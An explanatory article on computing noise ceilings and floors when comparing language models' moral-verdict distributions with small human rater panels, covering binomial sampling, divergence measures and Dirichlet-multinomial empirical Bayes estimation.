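# Noise ceilings for comparing AI models with human moral disagreement when each case has few raters

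## Why five votes are a noisy picture of moral disagreement

Many people now get advice on moral questions from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To find out how well these models reflect human moral opinion, researchers usually ask several people and the model to judge each case in a set of moral cases, then measure how far the model's answers differ from the people's.

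People disagree about many of these cases, so a model that reflects human opinion should reflect the disagreement as well as the most popular answer. But studies can often afford only five or ten human judgments per case, which give a rough picture of how thousands or millions of people would divide. Even a model that knew the true division exactly would look wrong when scored against five votes. A noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score we could expect from such a model.

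*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collects stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one story, the writer shuts the door on a salesman before he can speak. All seven commenters who gave a verdict sided with the writer, but a friend in the story thought shutting the door was rude.

The story is an *item*, a moral case that people and models judge. Each commenter is a *rater*, and K is the number of raters per item, here seven. The *vote split* is the share of raters' votes for each verdict, here 100% to 0%. The *population split* is what those shares would be if everyone in the target population judged the item. Nobody observes it directly, but the friend's reaction suggests that it is less lopsided here than the vote split. If one person in ten agreed with the friend, seven people picked at random would still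 all side with the author 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

The *model verdict distribution* is the set of probabilities a model gives to the possible verdicts. Researchers either read it from the model's internal word probabilities or ask the same question many times and count the answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used the second method with everyday dilemmas.

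### Why compare splits and not only majority answers

Older studies reduced the human votes to a single correct label, usually the majority verdict, and counted how often the model gave that label. This discards how divided people were. If 95% of people call one case acceptable and 55% call another acceptable, both cases get the same label, and a model that answers "acceptable" with total confidence scores perfectly on both. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, point out that a single verdict necessarily erases minority views.

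Close divisions are also common. In 56.8% of the question-country pairs in the national survey data that *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) covers, no answer drew more than 60% support. Those are general opinion questions, but moral cases vary in the same way. The 135 Reddit dilemmas selected for *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) range from near-consensus to an almost even split.

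Matching the whole split is called distributional pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines a model as distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each response as the reference population is. The same paper cautions that somebody has to choose the population in advance, and that a model that varies its answers in proportion to public opinion is a poor fit where its behaviour needs tight control. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical model that exactly matches a population's overall split but gets both groups within it wrong. Two equal-sized groups favour an option at rates of 80% and 20%, and the model reverses the two rates, so the average is 50% either way.

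These are good objections to treating a matched split as proof of a good model, but the measurement problem remains for any group whose split a researcher wants to match. Wu and Bodhwani note that the human target is itself estimated from observations and therefore uncertain, and an estimate from five raters is very uncertain.

### Drawing five raters from a divided population

Suppose a share p of the population finds an act acceptable. A researcher picks K people at random, each pick independent of the others, and counts the votes for "acceptable". The count follows the binomial distribution:

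$$P(k \text{ votes for "acceptable"}) = \binom{K}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{K-k}$$

The part with the powers is the probability of one particular sequence of k votes for "acceptable" and K − k votes against. The binomial coefficient in front is the number of possible orders for those votes.

Take an act that 70% of people find acceptable, and ask five of them.

| Votes for "acceptable" | Vote share | Probability |
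|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 16.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 60% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 40% | 13.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.2% |

The five raters are unanimous about 17% of the time, even though 30% of the population dissents. In the last three rows, which add up to about 16%, most raters hold the view that most of the population rejects. No sample of five can match the population's 70%, because five votes can only produce multiples of 20%.

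Ten raters do better than five. Their votes are unanimous in 2.8% of samples and have the wrong majority in 4.7%, but another 10.3% end in a five-five tie. The vote share is still exactly 70% in only 27% of samples.

The vote share among K raters equals the true share p on average, with a variance of p(1 − p)/K. For the 70/30 act, this gives a standard deviation (roughly, the typical error) of 20 percentage points with five raters and 14 with ten. Halving the error takes four times as many raters.

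Small samples also make people seem to agree more than they do. Two people picked at random from the 70/30 population disagree 42% of the time. Calculating the same figure from five-vote splits, as though each were the whole population, gives 34% on average, because a sample of K votes captures on average only (K − 1)/K of the disagreement. Estimates of entropy, another common measure of spread, have a similar bias when votes are few, and *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this bias for emotion labels.

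Inferring the population's split from the votes is harder still. The 70/30 population would produce a three-two vote for "acceptable" 31% of the time. An evenly divided population would also do so 31% of the time, and one in which 70% of people think the act is *wrong* would do so 13% of the time. The vote alone barely distinguishes the first two populations.

When raters can choose among more than two verdicts, the multinomial distribution takes the place of the binomial. If the population shares are p₁ to p_J, the probability of seeing n₁ to n_J votes is

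$$\frac{K!}{n_1! \cdots n_J!}\; p_1^{n_1} \cdots p_J^{n_J}$$

Lourie and colleagues use this version because their forum allows five verdicts. Small samples are less reliable when there are more possible verdicts. If a population splits 50/30/20 over three verdicts, about half of all five-person samples will miss at least one of them.

The model makes two assumptions that real studies only partly meet. The first is that the raters are independent, which is doubtful on a forum where people can read earlier comments. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to each post, partly for this reason. The second is that the raters represent the population the researcher cares about. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) states this assumption explicitly, while many comparisons rely on it without saying so. If the raters are all Reddit users,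 the binomial formula describes chance error only around the split among Reddit users.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) studied a task in which raters judge whether one sentence follows from another. They collected 100 new judgments for each of a set of items on which only three of the five original raters had chosen the majority label. The majority label changed for 25% of the items from one dataset and 32% of those from another. They also ran a small pilot with 50 new raters per item on 100 items where the original five had been unanimous. The new raters did not fully agree. The average entropy of their answers was 0.31, where zero means full agreement, compared with 0.80 for the closely divided items.

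These figures should not be applied directly to moral judgment. The task is linguistic, the items were deliberately chosen for having the closest votes, and the new raters came from a different pool with stricter screening. In one example, three of the five original raters thought that "a woman is listening to music" follows from a description of a woman wearing headphones, but only 7 of the 100 new raters agreed. If the true share were 7%, chance would produce three or more such votes out of five about 3 times in 1,000. That could happen somewhere in a dataset of 10,000 items, but a difference between the two pools of raters could also explain it.

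Redrawing the raters can also change how models rank. *STABLEVAL* (2026) proves that this can happen even if only one item's majority label depends on a single vote, provided the models' scores are close enough.

### Disagreement, sampling error and mistakes

Researchers use the word "noise" for several different things, and a noise ceiling deals with only some of them.

One is real disagreement, where people who have understood the case and thought about it still reach different verdicts. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that machine-learning researchers have wrongly treated this variation as a defect in their data, and separates it from errors such as attention slips. Real disagreement can be quite regular. In a case study on language inference in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement followed stable habits of individual raters and consistent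 alignments between pairs of them, a pattern that random slips would not produce. A model of human moral opinion should reproduce real disagreement, which is the 30% in the 70/30 split.

Sampling error comes from which people the researcher happened to ask. For the 70/30 act, two thirds of five-person samples show 60% or 80%, and the other third miss by more. These samples differ from the population only because of sampling error, since nobody in them changed their mind or misread the question. Sampling error shrinks as K grows, at the rate given above.

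Some answers are also careless or mistaken. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), a study of dilemmas in which killing one person saves five, 67 of the 461 people recruited online failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), eleven of a group of nineteen raters judging the safety of conversations contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Nie and colleagues gave would-be raters an entry test of five easy items, and about 40% failed it on the sentence task.

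Asking more people reduces sampling error, but it does not remove the effect of raters' mistakes. Suppose 10% of raters choose between two verdicts at random. A population split 70/30 then looks split 68/32, however many raters the study recruits. A population in complete agreement looks split 95/5, and five raters drawn from it will include at least one apparent dissenter 23% of the time. No one can tell from a single four-one vote whether the dissenting rater disagreed or made a mistake. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method for separating careless answers from disagreement between groups of raters. In its simulations, the method needed more raters per item as the minority group got smaller.

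Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the same people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Among the 288 who passed the checks both times, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. These people were paying attention, so it would be odd to call all of their changes mistakes. The sampling model can account for the changes if p is the probability that a randomly chosen person, on a randomly chosen day, gives the verdict "acceptable". But the model cannot separate out careless answers, so they also affect p unless the researcher screens them out beforehand.

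### The oracle

To measure how much sampling error worsens a model's score, Lourie and colleagues imagine an *oracle*, a classifier that "knows the probabilities, but not the annotations". It has the exact population split for every item but no information about which raters the study drew. No real model can be expected to do better, because the text of a moral case can't reveal which raters were drawn. The oracle's probabilities reflect how this pool of raters tends to answer, including any careless answers, rather than moral insight.

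The *noise ceiling* is the oracle's expected score against the observed votes. For example, a test might contain only 70/30 acts with five raters each, and give models a point for naming the raters' majority verdict. The oracle always names the verdict that 70% of people hold, and the majority of the five raters agrees with it 84% of the time. So the ceiling is 84%, and a model that scores 80% is close to the limit of what this test can measure.

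A divergence is any number that measures how far apart two distributions are. Lower is better, so the same limit becomes a *noise floor*, the mismatch that the oracle would still show. On the same test, suppose the measure is the absolute difference between the predicted share and the vote share. The oracle predicts 70% every time and misses by 10 points in two thirds of samples and by 30 points or more in the remaining third.

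The noise ceiling comes from neuroscience, where recordings of brain activity are so noisy that even a correct model predicts them imperfectly. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* defines the ceiling as the expected performance of the model that generated the responses. Psychologists have since adapted the idea to human judgments. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*, for example, applies it to the emotion labels that different people give to the same face.

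A model that reaches the ceiling may still be wrong. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains, for brain data, that such a model cannot be statistically rejected and that only more data could reveal its remaining faults. A low ceiling is therefore a weak test, and the ceiling depends heavily on the number of raters. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe images looked, and a model predicted the average rating. The highest expected correlation for any model was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

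A noise ceiling can also show that a model predicts human judgments poorly. The images in that study had 7.4 ratings each on average, which put the ceiling at 0.74, and the model's correlation was 0.26. Sampling error explains some of the gap between 0.26 and a perfect 1, but most of it comes from the model's own errors. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for nine older language models, which had to predict which of two sentences people would find more likely. Over the full set of trials, all nine, including GPT-2, scored below even the lower estimate of the ceiling.

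Published comparisons of models with human moral judgment often report a gap without a noise ceiling. If a model's split differs from the human votes by 20 or 25 points on average, a reader cannot tell from that number whether the model has misjudged people or the study asked too few of them. The reader also needs to know how large the gap would be for an oracle that knew the true split.

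## Choosing a measure of mismatch and calculating its noise floor

The oracle's gap depends on the measure. For the 70/30 act with five raters, it averages 0.17 in absolute difference, 0.04 in squared error, 0.12 in KL divergence and 0.61 in cross-entropy.

For an item with C possible verdicts, let $p_j$ be the share of the population that would choose verdict j, $v_j$ the share of the K raters who chose it, and $q_j$ the model's probability for it. A measure d compares v with q. The oracle's answer is q = p, so its floor is the average of d over every vote split that K raters could produce:

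$$\text{floor} = \sum_{v} P(v)\, d(v, p)$$

The binomial formula gives P(v) when there are two verdicts, and the multinomial formula gives it when there are more. With two verdicts and five raters, the sum has six terms, so a spreadsheet is enough. Figures below without a named source are calculated from this sum and assume the population split is known, though a real study has to estimate it.

### Absolute difference and total variation

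With two verdicts, the simplest measure is |v − q|, the gap between the share of raters who said "acceptable" and the model's probability for that verdict. The average over all items is the mean absolute error. The oracle's expected error has a closed form:

$$E|v-p| = \frac{2\nu}{K}\binom{K}{\nu}p^{\nu}(1-p)^{K-\nu+1}$$

Here ν is the smallest whole number greater than Kp. For the 70/30 act and five raters, Kp is 3.5, so ν is 4 and the floor is 0.173.

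| Raters | 50/50 item | 70/30 item | 90/10 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.112 | 0.070 |
| 32 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.024 |

*Mean absolute error of the oracle (arithmetic).*

The floor is lower for lopsided items, and zero for an item on which everybody agrees. Two studies with five raters each can therefore have quite different floors if one chose more divisive cases. With five raters, a common shortcut, √(2p(1 − p)/(πK)), is about 5% too low for an even split and 9% too low for a 90/10 split.

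Real raters follow the same pattern. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) drew small groups from the 100 judgments per item that Nie and colleagues had collected. The average error in the shares of the less popular verdicts, measured against all 100 judgments, was 0.097 with five raters and 0.068 with ten. The error with five raters was thus 1.4 times the error with ten, about what the square-root rule predicts.

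Total variation extends the absolute difference to any number of verdicts:

$$TV(v,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j}|v_j - q_j|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical splits to 1 for splits with no verdict in common. Its floor is half the sum of the binomial floors for the separate verdicts. If a population splits 50/30/20 over three verdicts, the oracle scores 0.25 with five raters and 0.17 with ten. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) halves the summed differences between verdict shares, but some researchers don't. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) uses the full sum, so the same oracle scores 0.49 with five raters.

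Total variation ignores the order of the verdicts, which matters when people answer on a scale from "completely wrong" to "completely fine". The earth mover's distance takes order into account. It is the smallest total, over all ways of turning one split into the other, of the probability moved times the distance it moves. On a scale with equal steps, this equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two cumulative shares at each step. If opinion is spread evenly over a five-point scale, the oracle's prediction is on average 0.59 of a step away from the split among five raters.

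A less obvious fault of absolute difference is that the oracle does not always get the best score. For a 90/10 item, 59% of five-person samples are unanimous for the majority view, so a model that answers "100%" has a mean absolute error of 0.100, against 0.118 for the oracle. On the 70/30 act, a model that answers "80%" scores 0.167 and the oracle 0.173. The best answer under this measure is the median vote share across possible samples, which can differ noticeably from the true share when there are few raters. An overconfident model can therefore score slightly below the "floor" without having any information the oracle lacks.

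### Squared error

Squared error does not have this problem. Write v − q as (v − p) + (p − q), square it, and average over all possible groups of raters. The cross term disappears because the vote share equals p on average, which leaves

$$E(v-q)^2 = (p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

The first term is the model's real error and the second is the floor. The formula is exact for any number of raters. With five raters, the floor is 0.05 for an even split, 0.042 for 70/30 and 0.018 for 90/10. With ten raters, each floor is half as high. The model that answers "80%" on the 70/30 act now correctly scores worse than the oracle, at 0.052 compared with 0.042.

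Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, the floor can't exceed 1/(4K), a limit that is useful when nobody knows how divided the population is. With five raters the limit is 0.05, which corresponds to a root mean squared error of about 22 percentage points. If a model's error over a large set of items is clearly larger than that, the small number of raters can't fully explain it. The limit assumes that the researcher reads the model's probabilities directly rather than estimating them from repeated answers.

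The Brier score is the squared error summed over all verdicts, and its floor is (1 − Σp²)/K. With two verdicts this is twice the figure above, because the same error counts once for "acceptable" and once for "not acceptable". Kohli uses the summed version and notes that it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities.

If items have different numbers of raters, the floor has to be calculated from each item's own K. *SCRUPLES* has 626,714 judgments on 32,766 stories, an average of 19 per story, but Lourie and colleagues report a median of eight. A few very popular stories pull up the average. For an evenly split story with eight votes, the floor is 0.031, more than twice the 0.013 calculated from the average of 19.

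### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Cross-entropy is the average penalty for each rater's verdict, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that verdict:

$$H(v,q) = -\sum_j v_j \ln q_j$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. Lourie and colleagues made cross-entropy their main score for the *SCRUPLES* models. The oracle's expected cross-entropy is easy to work out, because its own probabilities $p_j$ are fixed and only the votes vary:

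$$E[H(v,p)] = -\sum_j E[v_j]\ln p_j = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j = H(p)$$

H(p) is the entropy of the population split, which measures how divided people are. For the 70/30 act it is 0.61 nats, regardless of the number of raters. A model's expected score is H(p) plus the KL divergence of the model from the population, so the excess over the floor is the model's real error, as with squared error.

Calculating the entropy from the raw votes gives a floor that is too low on average. Five-person samples from the 70/30 population have an average entropy of only 0.49 nats, partly because one sample in six is unanimous and has an entropy of zero. A researcher who used 0.49 as the floor would wrongly conclude that the oracle scored 0.12 nats worse than the best possible. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove that this average shortfall in entropy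 equals the expected KL divergence between the sample and the population.

KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is cross-entropy minus the entropy of the votes:

$$KL(v\,\|\,q) = \sum_j v_j \ln\frac{v_j}{q_j} = H(v,q) - H(v)$$

Its floor for the 70/30 act is thus 0.61 − 0.49 = 0.12 nats with five raters, and 0.055 with ten. Arora and colleagues also derive the usual approximation. When v is close to p, the divergence is roughly $\sum_j (v_j-p_j)^2/(2p_j)$. The average of $(v_j-p_j)^2$ is $p_j(1-p_j)/K$, as in the section on squared error, and this gives

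$$E[KL(v\,\|\,p)] \approx \sum_j \frac{1-p_j}{2K} = \frac{C-1}{2K}$$

The formula is convenient because it doesn't depend on the population split p. But it relies on the observed split being close to p, and a split among five votes often isn't.

| Population split | KL floor, 5 raters | Jensen-Shannon floor, 5 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| 70/30 | 0.120 | 0.035 |
| 90/10 | 0.106 | 0.030 |
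| 98/2 | 0.049 | 0.011 |
| *Approximate formula* | *0.100* | *0.025* |

*Exact floors in nats, with the approximations for comparison (arithmetic).*

The formula underestimates the noise floor for divided items and gives about twice the correct value for near-consensus items. The error grows with the number of possible verdicts. With five equally popular verdicts and five raters, for example, the formula gives 0.40, but the exact floor is 0.49.

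Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, study these approximations for banks that monitor credit-risk models. They want at least five expected observations in every category, which takes 17 raters for the 70/30 act and 50 for a 90/10 item. Five raters can't meet this standard, because the expected counts for all the verdicts add up to five. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, quote an upper limit that is safer for small samples. The expected divergence is never more than ln(1 + (C − 1)/K), which is 0.18 for two verdicts and five raters. Where possible, it is better to compute the exact sum.

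The same paper shows that, in large samples, 2K times the KL divergence follows a chi-square distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. With two possible verdicts, the standard deviation on a single item is therefore 1.4 times the floor, so a KL score for one moral case gives very little information. An average over several hundred cases varies much less.

Some studies correlate the model's entropy with the raters' entropy to test whether the model is less certain on divisive cases. Small samples limit this correlation too. In Kohli's data, the entropy of three raters' votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 raters' votes. The correlation was 0.74 with ten raters and 0.85 with twenty.

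KL is also the measure most likely to fail. If the model gives zero probability to a verdict that even one rater chose, the average score over the whole test is infinite. For this reason, a simple baseline in *SCRUPLES* that put all its probability on one verdict has no cross-entropy score. Reversing the order, so that the calculation divides the model's probabilities by the vote shares, is worse because even the oracle gets an infinite score whenever the raters are unanimous.

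Many researchers add a tiny constant to the zeros, but the result then depends on the constant. Suppose the raters split four to one and the model puts 100% on the majority answer. With a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ the KL divergence is 4.1 nats, and with 10⁻⁶ it is 2.3. A Dirichlet prior fills the empty categories less arbitrarily.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite scores by comparing each split with the midpoint between them, a = ½(v + q):

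$$JS(v,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(v\,\|\,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(q\,\|\,a)$$

A verdict that appears in either split also appears in the midpoint, so the measure never divides by zero. It is symmetric, and it lies between 0 and 1 when the logarithms are base two. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) interprets the divergence as the average amount of information that a single answer gives about which split it came from, when a coin toss decides which of the two splits to draw from.

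Each split is half as far from the midpoint as from the other split, and these divergences grow with the square of the distance, so the floor is approximately a quarter of the KL floor, or (C − 1)/(8K). With five raters, this approximation is too low by more than a quarter for the 70/30 act, as the table above shows.

Studies that use Jensen-Shannon divergence often report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon *distance*. Nie and colleagues did so for language inference, and *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) does so for datasets with several raters per item. Taking the square root makes small values much larger. On the 70/30 act with five raters, the oracle's average divergence is 0.05 in base two, while its average distance is 0.18. Both quantities are abbreviated JSD, so readers have to check the formula before comparing a score with any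 floor.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) prefers Jensen-Shannon to KL because it is symmetric and bounded. The software still sometimes returned infinity when a model's answers were all the same, so the researchers added 10⁻¹⁰ to every probability in those cases. The infinity came from rounding, since the true value is finite. A more serious weakness for noise floors is that Jensen-Shannon, unlike squared error, does not separate neatly into the model's error plus a sampling term. It also does not guarantee that the oracle gets the lowest expected score.

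### When the model's answers are a sample too

So far we have assumed that the model's probabilities are known exactly. When a study estimates them from M repeated answers, those answers are a small sample, as the human ratings are. The two samples will usually differ even if the model's underlying probabilities match the population perfectly.

| Raters = model answers | 50/50 item | 70/30 item | 90/10 item |
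|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.223 | 0.130 |
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.100 |
| 32 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.034 |

*Mean absolute gap between K raters and M = K answers from a model that matches the population exactly (arithmetic).*

With five raters and five model answers, a perfect model is off by 25 points on average for an evenly split item. In a study of that size, a gap of 20 or 25 points on closely divided cases would be no evidence against the model.

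Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, makes the same point for political scientists, who use the earth mover's distance to compare voters with their representatives and, more recently, real survey respondents with simulated ones. Sampling errors tend to cancel out in a difference between two averages, which can be positive or negative, but they add up in a distance, which can't be negative. Hung also warns that the usual bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to put an interval around the distance, does not remove the bias, because the observed data are already too far apart.

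For squared error the extra noise is simple to add:

$$E(\hat q - v)^2 = (p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K} + \frac{q(1-q)}{M}$$

Here $\hat q$ is the share of the model's M answers that say "acceptable" and q is the model's underlying probability. For KL and Jensen-Shannon, Karasan and Hekimoğlu show that the approximate floors become (C − 1)/2 and (C − 1)/8 times (1/K + 1/M). But KL has a serious problem when M is small, because it is infinite whenever the model's sample leaves out a verdict that some rater chose. With five raters and five model answers, this happens 14% of the time on the 70/30 act and 24% of the time on a 90/10 item, even though the model is perfect.

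The entropy estimated from the model's answers is also too low when M is small. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), which sampled five answers at each step of a model's reasoning, calculates that the standard correction adds 0.1 nats when two different answers appear. This is the same (C − 1)/(2K) term, with M in place of K. The correction adds nothing when all five answers agree, so it only partly removes the bias. For a 70/30 split, it raises the average estimate from 0.49 to 0.57 nats, while the true entropy is 0.61.

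Extra model answers are usually much cheaper than extra raters, so this noise is largely avoidable. On an evenly split item with five raters, going from five model answers to ten lowers the expected gap from 0.246 to 0.218. A hundred answers lower it to 0.188, which matches the floor for exact probabilities to three decimals. As a rule of thumb, collecting ten times as many model answers as raters keeps the model's share of the squared-error noise to about a tenth of the raters' share. In their simulations of model comparisons, Pandita and colleagues let the ideal model give K answers per item, as many as there are raters. The resulting floor is appropriate for a study that does the same, but it is higher than the oracle's.

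The German parliamentary study, in which people and models labelled statements about migration, shows how a raw distance can mislead. The combined models differed from the human labels by 0.49 in total variation, on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers split the human labels into two groups, the groups differed from each other by 0.45, averaged over ten splits. With broader categories, the models' distance was 0.32 and the human one 0.19, so the gap between them was clearer. The human figure is not quite a floor for the models, because each group's labels are noisier than the full panel's.

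### Which measure to use

| Measure | Oracle's floor | 70/30 act, 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference (two verdicts) | binomial sum | 0.173 | 0.112 |
| Squared error (one verdict) | p(1 − p)/K | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| Cross-entropy | H(p) | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| KL divergence, votes first | ≈ (C − 1)/(2K) | 0.120 | 0.055 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ≈ (C − 1)/(8K) | 0.035 | 0.015 |

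*Exact values (arithmetic), with logarithmic measures in nats.*

Squared error is probably the best measure for testing whether a model's error is larger than chance. Its floor is exact with any number of raters, the model's real error adds directly to that floor, and a probability of zero causes no special problems. This simple structure also makes it the easiest measure to correct for bias. However, its units are hard to interpret, and few readers would know how large a squared error of 0.042 is.

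Absolute difference and total variation are easier to explain, since readers understand "off by 17 points" without further explanation. They suit the headline figure, provided the study reports the noise floor beside it and treats small differences between models with suspicion, because the median effect can reverse the order of two models when one is slightly overconfident.

Cross-entropy suits studies that read probabilities directly from the model, especially if rare but confident mistakes matter. If one rater in five chose a verdict and the model gave it a probability of 0.001, that verdict alone adds 1.4 nats to the model's score, more than twice the oracle's whole score on the 70/30 act. KL with the votes first ranks models in the same order as cross-entropy because the entropy of the votes is the same for every model, so choosing between them only changes which floor to subtract. Jensen-Shannon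 is the fallback when some probabilities are zero and a study needs a bounded score. Its floor should come from the exact sum.

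## Estimating the population split with a Dirichlet model

To calculate a floor for a real study, a researcher first has to estimate the population split. Using the vote split as the estimate works badly because a unanimous item would get a floor of zero, as though nobody in the population disagreed. Any model that predicted a few dissenters would then appear to have more error than chance would explain.

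A better estimate combines the item's own votes with how divided people usually are on the other items. The standard tool for this is the Dirichlet-multinomial model, which Lourie and colleagues applied to moral judgments. Pandita and colleagues chose it for their simulations partly because it gives steadier estimates when data are scarce.

### Prior, votes and posterior

With two verdicts, the model starts from a Beta distribution, which describes how population shares vary from item to item before anyone has voted. It gives each possible share p a density proportional to

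$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

This is the *prior*. Its average is a/(a + b) and its weight is s = a + b. The larger the weight, the more tightly the shares cluster around the average.

Then k of the K raters vote "acceptable". The probability of that result contains the factor $p^k(1-p)^{K-k}$, and Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior:

$$p^{a+k-1}(1-p)^{b+K-k-1}$$

The product is another Beta distribution, called the *posterior*, with the vote counts added to a and b. It shows which population shares remain plausible after the vote. In effect, a and b are imaginary votes that the researcher adds to the real ones.

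The Dirichlet distribution does the same job for any number of verdicts. It has one parameter $\alpha_j$ per verdict, and after $n_j$ raters choose verdict j, the parameter becomes $\alpha_j + n_j$. With s now the sum of all the $\alpha_j$, the posterior mean and variance are

$$m_j = \frac{\alpha_j+n_j}{s+K}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{m_j(1-m_j)}{s+K+1}$$

The mean can also be written as a weighted average of the vote share and the prior's average:

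$$m_j = \frac{K}{K+s}\,v_j + \frac{s}{K+s}\cdot\frac{\alpha_j}{s}$$

The pull towards the prior's average is called shrinkage. It is strong when raters are few and fades as K grows.

Since every $\alpha_j$ is above zero, every verdict gets a nonzero estimate, which prevents infinite KL scores. Suppose a model gives the same answer ten times and the raters split four to one in favour of it. Adding half an imaginary vote to each verdict in the model's counts puts its probability for the other verdict at 4.5%. The KL divergence is then 0.16 nats, compared with more than 2 using the tiny constants in the previous section.

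### A four-one vote under three priors

Suppose four of five raters call an act acceptable. The table shows the estimate under three priors, each with a mean of 50%.

| | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the vote* | | | |
| Chance that two people disagree about an item | 25% | 40% | 48% |
| Items on which at least 90% of people agree | 41% | 6% | almost none |
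| *After a 4–1 vote* | | | |
| Estimated share for "acceptable" | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Chance that most people side with the lone dissenter | 9% | 14% | 27% |

*Posterior for one item with five raters (arithmetic).*

Beta(0.5, 0.5) is U-shaped, with most items near consensus one way or the other. A researcher who uses it assumes that people agree about most moral cases, so a 4–1 vote is good evidence of a lopsided population. Under Beta(2, 2), moderate splits are common and near-unanimity is rare. Under Beta(10, 10), 63% of items have between 40% and 60% of the population on each side, so a 4–1 vote is mostly luck and the estimate stays close to an even split.

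The three estimates differ by 19 points even though the votes are the same. With 100 raters and an 80–20 vote, they would be 0.80, 0.79 and 0.75.

### Fitting the prior to the whole dataset

If the study has many items, we can estimate how divided people usually are from the votes instead of guessing. With five raters per item, about 49% of items would be unanimous under a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, 21% under Beta(2, 2) and 9% under Beta(10, 10). If a fifth of the items in a dataset are unanimous, Beta(2, 2) fits much better than the other two.

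Maximum likelihood makes this comparison for every possible prior and for every vote count, not only the unanimous ones. Averaging the multinomial formula over all the splits that a Dirichlet prior allows gives the probability of one item's votes:

$$P(n \mid \alpha) = \frac{K!}{\prod_j n_j!}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(s)}{\Gamma(s+K)}\prod_j\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_j+n_j)}{\Gamma(\alpha_j)}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The researcher multiplies these probabilities over all items and finds the α that makes the product largest. Lourie and colleagues advise working with logarithms, since the gamma function quickly exceeds the largest number a computer can represent. The researcher then adds each item's votes to the fitted α to get that item's posterior. Estimating the prior from the same data is called *empirical Bayes*.

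The method needs at least two raters on many of the items. With one rater per item, all three priors in the table predict "acceptable" votes on half the items. With two raters per item, the predicted share of items on which they agree is 75%, 60% or 52%, depending on the prior. Items with one rater help estimate the prior's average but not its weight.

Agreement within items is also what separates real variation from sampling noise. The vote shares in a dataset vary for two reasons:

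$$\text{Var}(v) = \text{Var}(p) + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{K}$$

The left side can be measured directly. The last term, the squared-error floor averaged over items, can be estimated without any prior because k(K − k)/(K(K − 1)) equals p(1 − p) on average. With one rater, this formula divides by zero, which is the same limitation as before. Suppose vote shares among five raters have a mean of 50% and a variance of 0.09, and the formula gives an average of 0.20. Sampling noise then accounts for 0.20/5 = 0.04 of the variance, and real differences between items account for the remaining 0.05. The standard deviation is 30 points for the raw vote shares but only about 22 for the population shares. A Beta(2, 2) prior has exactly this population variance.

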